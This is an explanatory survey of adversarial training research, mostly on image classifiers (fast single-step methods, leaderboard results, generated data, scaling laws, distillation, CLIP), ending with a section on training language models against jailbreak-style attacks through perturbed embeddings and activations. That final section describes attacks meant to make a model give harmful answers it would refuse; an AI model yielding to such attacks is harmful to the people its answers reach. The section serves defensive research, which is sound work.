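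Both accounts fit the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017, where the training loss is small but the network is still vulnerable. They differ on why training leads there. A network that can infer the label from the perturbation should have a lower training loss. The jump in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% suggests that it does, but Pan found no such gain. Repeating the straight-line measurement without label smoothing would help settle this.

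### How close to PGD training?

Pan and Yao compared more than twenty methods in one code base. Every network in the table had a budget of 8/255, 100 epochs of training and averaged weights. The accuracies are means of three runs, and the times are for CIFAR-10:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
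| PGD | 82.4% | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 21.8% | 13.5% | 33 |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| FGSM from the clean image | 69.2% | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |

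LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training to prevent the collapse, is about as robust as PGD training on all three datasets. Pan is also its first author. Its clean accuracy is lower, most of all on CIFAR-100, where it reaches 50.5%, compared with 57.6% for PGD training. NuAT, which penalises differences between the clean and attacked scores of a whole batch, does slightly better on CIFAR-10 but fails on the harder datasets. N-FGSM is the simplest good choice, since it is almost as robust as GradAlign on CIFAR-10 and takes a third of the time.

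According to the benchmark's summary, single-step methods can match or exceed PGD training. Part of that impression comes from a second PGD entry without averaged weights, which scores only 44.3% on CIFAR-10. Some collapses also don't appear in the table because Pan and Yao tested the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which is how plain FGSM training gets its 37.3%.

Pan later used the running average to reset training. Whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value, the training weights are reset to their average. A method with penalties similar to NuAT's had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset added, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet the combination scored 27.15% and 20.47%, slightly above PGD training, with about half the compute. However, the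 reset never took effect on those two datasets, so those results came from the penalties, whose strength Pan had adjusted for each dataset. The reset also doesn't make plain FGSM training work, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

Tuning is the main target of Teymourian and colleagues. They argue that a fast method saves little if every new dataset requires a search for settings. Their method, SORA, chooses the step size from the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the random start and g′ the gradient at the attacked image, which the backward pass for the weight update can also supply. The share of the slope that remains after the step is

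v = sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁

If a step of 0.02 leaves 80% of the slope, and the slope keeps falling at the same rate, the loss peaks at a step of 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.1. SORA uses a running average of v from earlier batches in this formula, caps the result at 2ε, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that limit.

The random draw again adds variety. Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes and found that its accuracy was high at 6/255 but much lower at 2/255, so it had adapted to particular step lengths. They also found that the agreement between g and g′ began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated, which gives an early warning for almost no extra computation.

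On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step almost throughout, so the step size hardly varied. Adapting it mattered on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, where fixing the step size cut SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. SORA kept 35.5% accuracy there under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its lead over N-FGSM was smaller, 18.6% to 15.5%, with clean accuracy of 57.3% and 49.4%. The competing methods used the best settings from earlier papers, which could have hurt them on new data. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

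## What do current robust models keep from PGD training and TRADES?

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the public leaderboard still minimises the TRADES loss and uses ten PGD steps for the inner search. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is about 74%, compared with 53% for the 2019 TRADES model. Since the objective has hardly changed, nearly all of the increase comes from larger networks, longer training and hundreds of millions of artificial images. On ImageNet, leading models train on images produced by only three PGD steps. Later work has mostly changed the target against which the network's output under attack is compared, and the same choice arises in models that combine images with text.

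### The leaderboard

These are some CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, at a budget of about 8/255. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any known attack, usually AutoAttack.

| Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 100 million generated images, 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| TRADES with 50 million generated images, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
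| TRADES with 300 million generated images, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that the last model still ranked first in June 2026. That may partly reflect a lack of new entries, because *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

One entry reaches a higher AutoAttack accuracy, 75.3%, by adding MeanSparse to the 2024 model. MeanSparse removes small variations of a trained network's internal features around their mean. But this operation interferes with the gradients, much as thermometer encoding did in 2018. When the attack used a smooth approximation of the operation to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 73.1%, below that of the unmodified network. Another network scored 71.1% unmodified and 72.1% with MeanSparse, but 68.9% when the attack used the smooth approximation.

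Some other entries combine a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS reaches 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 69.7% under attack, which is about two points higher than the 2023 model in the table on clean images and one point lower under attack.

Robust models still lose clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust leaderboard models with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ordinary networks' figures come from published papers and model collections. Many of the robust networks were trained with extra or generated images, so the gap might be larger if the ordinary networks had them too.

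On ImageNet, the top entry that Bunzel lists is a version of Swin-L, a large image transformer, with MeanSparse added. It scores 78.8% on clean images and 62.1% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. Bunzel mentions no attack adapted to MeanSparse here, so the CIFAR-10 results are a reason for caution. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives figures for four networks without it, all trained with three-step PGD and tested on the same 1,000 images:

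| Network | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The best ImageNet model from Rice and colleagues in 2020 kept 37.3% accuracy at this budget, under a weaker attack. Network size accounts for only part of the differences in the table. ResNet-101 trained on a shorter schedule, while the other three trained for 300 epochs with stronger data augmentation (random alterations such as crops and colour changes).

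### Images from diffusion models

Robust self-training used additional unlabelled photographs. From 2021, researchers generated images instead. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. Once trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it can produce as many new images as needed.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) asked whether a newer diffusion model would help more, even though people could not tell its images from those of the older one. They kept almost the same training procedure and replaced the images. The new generator accepts a class as input, so each image comes with a label. For their smaller experiments, they generated five million images, scored them with an ordinary network, and kept the best fifth of each class.

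Each training batch mixes real and generated images, with 30% real when there are a million generated images and 20% real when there are more. An epoch is still 50,000 images, so the time per epoch does not change. The loss is TRADES with β = 5.

The following results are for a wide network after 400 epochs. "Best" is the highest accuracy during training, as estimated with a separate validation set for AutoAttack:

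| Generated images | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 88.2% | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 90.8% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

With half a million images or more, robust overfitting disappears, so early stopping no longer matters. This supports the view that robust overfitting results from too few training images.

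The benefit seems to level off after a million images, which the paper attributes to the network's limited capacity. Training length must also matter, because a run of 400 epochs uses 20 million images in total and so leaves most of a set of 50 million unused. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, increasing the epochs from 400 to 2,400 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. A larger network, trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million images, reached the 70.7% on the leaderboard.

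The quality of the generated images also affects robust accuracy. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. With five denoising steps, the generator had an FID of 35.5, and training with a million of its images gave 57.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, which was still better than using no generated images. With 20 steps, the FID was 1.8 and the accuracy 63.4%.

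On Tiny ImageNet, the gain from generated images depended on the generator's training data. Without generated images, AutoAttack accuracy was 21.6%. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised it to 23.4%, while adding a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. The second generator was trained on many more photographs, so part of that gain comes indirectly from additional data.

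More data also makes the trade-off that β controls much narrower, at least over the values compared here. In the 2019 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, raising β from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised robustness by 2.4. With a million generated images, the same change lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raises robustness by 1.0. Going from 5 to 8 then lowers clean accuracy by another 0.9 points without improving robustness.

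A diffusion model can provide a training signal as well as images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent improvements across datasets.

### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

If data and computation brought most of the progress, more of both might finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of different quality, using TRADES with β = 5. They then fitted the test loss under attack with the formula

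L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become, and both B and E depend on the FID of the images. In the fit, E is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. With good images, a hundred times as much computation is best used on a network about 9 times as large and a dataset about 11 times as large. With the worst images, a simpler version of the analysis gives a network about 29 times as large and a dataset only 3.5 times as large, because adding more poor images helps little.

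By this standard, the 2023 record model was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images. It reached 71.6% AutoAttack accuracy, about a point higher. Their largest run, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, produced the 73.7% model at the top of the leaderboard.

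The same formula predicts that accuracy will stop rising at about 90%. Even with unlimited perfect data, approaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The exact numbers are uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond the tested range, from one family of networks and one training method. The practical conclusion, that more compute alone is not a realistic route to robustness, is safer because it depends only on the slow improvement within that range. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* also derives scaling laws, and its title states a similar conclusion.

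To find out why a ceiling might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and got about 64% right on average. If people also correctly labelled every image that the network did, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

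Three people and GPT-4 labelled attacked images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%.

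This undermines the usual reason for choosing 8/255, that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. For about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, an attack on a robust network seems able to change what people see. The estimate is rough because the three labellers were all researchers on the project, and they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so some of their errors come from small and unclear photographs. But if the estimate is approximately right, 100% robust accuracy is the wrong goal for this benchmark.

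### Do robust networks make the same mistakes as people?

Attacks on robust networks often fool people too, which could mean that these networks classify images the way people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this with the four ImageNet networks in the table above. An image generator produced 1,008 pictures that two of the networks classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two classes.

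Each network matched people's choices about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The average had to be close to 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with whatever the person chooses. One network could still have done clearly better than the others, but none of the four did. People agreed with one another far more often. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

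A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So robust networks share something with human vision. But training that keeps the answer constant in a small ball around each photograph covers only a tiny part of the possible images, and it does not determine where the boundary between two classes lies elsewhere.

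### The decoupled KL loss

The TRADES penalty has changed less than the data, but *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2024) proposes a new version. The paper starts from the gradient of the KL divergence, which has two quite different parts.

Let a be the network's scores for the clean image and b its scores for the attacked one, with probabilities p and q. The gradient with respect to the attacked score of class i is qᵢ − pᵢ, which the TRADES attack also uses. It equals the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with the clean prediction p as the label. The gradient with respect to the clean score is

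Σⱼ pᵢpⱼ · [(aᵢ − aⱼ) − (bᵢ − bⱼ)]

This is the gradient of a weighted squared error. For each pair of classes, the error is the squared difference between their score gap on the clean image and their score gap on the attacked image, weighted by pᵢpⱼ.

Suppose an attack moves a two-class prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4). The first part has a size of 0.30 and raises the attacked score of the first class. The second part has a size of 0.09 × (2.20 − 0.41) = 0.16 and lowers the clean score of that class. If the clean prediction were (0.999, 0.001) instead, the attack would change the gap between the scores far more, but the second part would shrink to 0.0065 because the product of the two clean probabilities would fall from 0.09 to about 0.001.

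Cui and colleagues leave the cross-entropy part unchanged and change the squared error in two ways. The squared error in the original divergence affects only the clean scores, and they make it act on the attacked scores too, so it pulls both sets toward each other. They also replace the weights pᵢpⱼ, which depend on one image's prediction, with weights from the average prediction for all images of the same class, so a single overconfident or mistaken prediction has less influence.

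The gain is small when the training data are the same. On RobustBench, a wide network trained with the new loss and 20 million generated images has 67.7% robust accuracy, compared with 67.3% for the 2023 TRADES model with the same network and number of images. The new loss also gives 0.3 points lower clean accuracy. Without generated images, a wide network trained with the new loss reaches 57.1% robust accuracy, four points above the 2019 TRADES model. Much of that difference could come from better training settings, as a 2020 method that also perturbs the network's weights during training had already reached 56.2% on the same architecture.

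### Learning from a teacher

In adversarial distillation, a network learns to match its output on an attacked image to the prediction of an already robust network, called the teacher, instead of to its own prediction on the clean image. The hope is that a small network can learn more from a strong teacher's probabilities than from the label alone.

However, a more robust teacher can make the student less robust. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks of each size on CIFAR-10, using PGD training, TRADES and distillation from four teachers, with ten random seeds for each. Even at peak robustness, all 60 small MobileNet-V2 networks failed on the same 8,979 of the 50,000 training images. The number was 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a wide network.

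Larger networks can learn many of these images, so the images themselves are not faulty. If the teacher is confident about an image the student cannot learn, the student can match the teacher only by memorising irrelevant details, which leads to robust overfitting. The student has little to memorise when the teacher is unsure. Lee and Chung prove this for a two-layer network designed so that it cannot detect one of the useful features. In their experiments on real images, the teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images predicted the student's robustness well.

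### Fine-tuning large vision models

Training a large model from scratch on attacked images takes a lot of computation, so researchers increasingly start from an existing model. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues found that about 5% of the weights in an image transformer received 68% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Their method updates only those weights and works with the loss from PGD training, TRADES or MART. Compared with updating every weight, it made one of their three transformers more robust and the other two nearly as robust.

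Setting these weights to zero in a trained model cut accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, while removing a random 5% of the weights left it at 39.5%. But zeroing the selected weights also cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so they are important to the model in general, not only for robustness.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and places matching pairs close together. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP has no fixed set of classes, so it isn't obvious what adversarial training should use as the target. Many larger systems use CLIP's image encoder to process images.

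Mao and colleagues adapted PGD training to CLIP in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). The attack lowers the match between an image and the phrase for its true class, and the weight update raises it again. The method needs labelled images, and it can pull the encoder towards the classes used in fine-tuning at the expense of everything else CLIP has learned.

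Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, used no labels. If φ₀ is the original image encoder, with its weights fixed, and φ the one in training, they minimise the average of

max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

The attack pushes the embedding as far as it can from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. The resulting loss resembles the TRADES penalty but doesn't need a separate loss on clean images. The TRADES penalty is zero when δ = 0, whatever the network predicts. Here, the loss at δ = 0 is the distance between the new and original embeddings of the clean image, and the maximum over δ is at least that large. A low loss therefore keeps the encoder close to the original on both clean and attacked images. The new encoder can replace the original inside a larger vision-language model without retraining the rest.

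### Language models

An attacker usually wants a language model to give a harmful answer that it would normally refuse. The input is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and a token can't change by a small amount as a pixel can. Searching for the worst sequence means testing many replacements one after another, which is too slow to repeat at every training step.

Researchers therefore moved the inner search inside the model. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb the activations in several of the model's layers. Both are continuous, so gradient steps and a projection work much as they do for images. A training step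 goes as follows:

1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal.
2. Search within a fixed distance for the change to the embeddings or activations that makes the harmful answer most likely.
3. With that change in place, update the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. Also train on ordinary conversations without any attack.

The last step serves the same purpose as the clean loss in TRADES. Without it, a model could minimise the loss by refusing every request. For harmless requests, Sheshadri and colleagues either train on good answers or penalise the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The second option uses a fixed copy of the model as the reference, as in the work on CLIP.

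Many of the perturbed embeddings and activations correspond to no text that anyone could type, so the search may prepare the model for impossible inputs, and robustness to it does not guarantee robustness to real prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their models with real prompts and found them more robust than models from an earlier method that searched over actual tokens. Their method also used far less computation.
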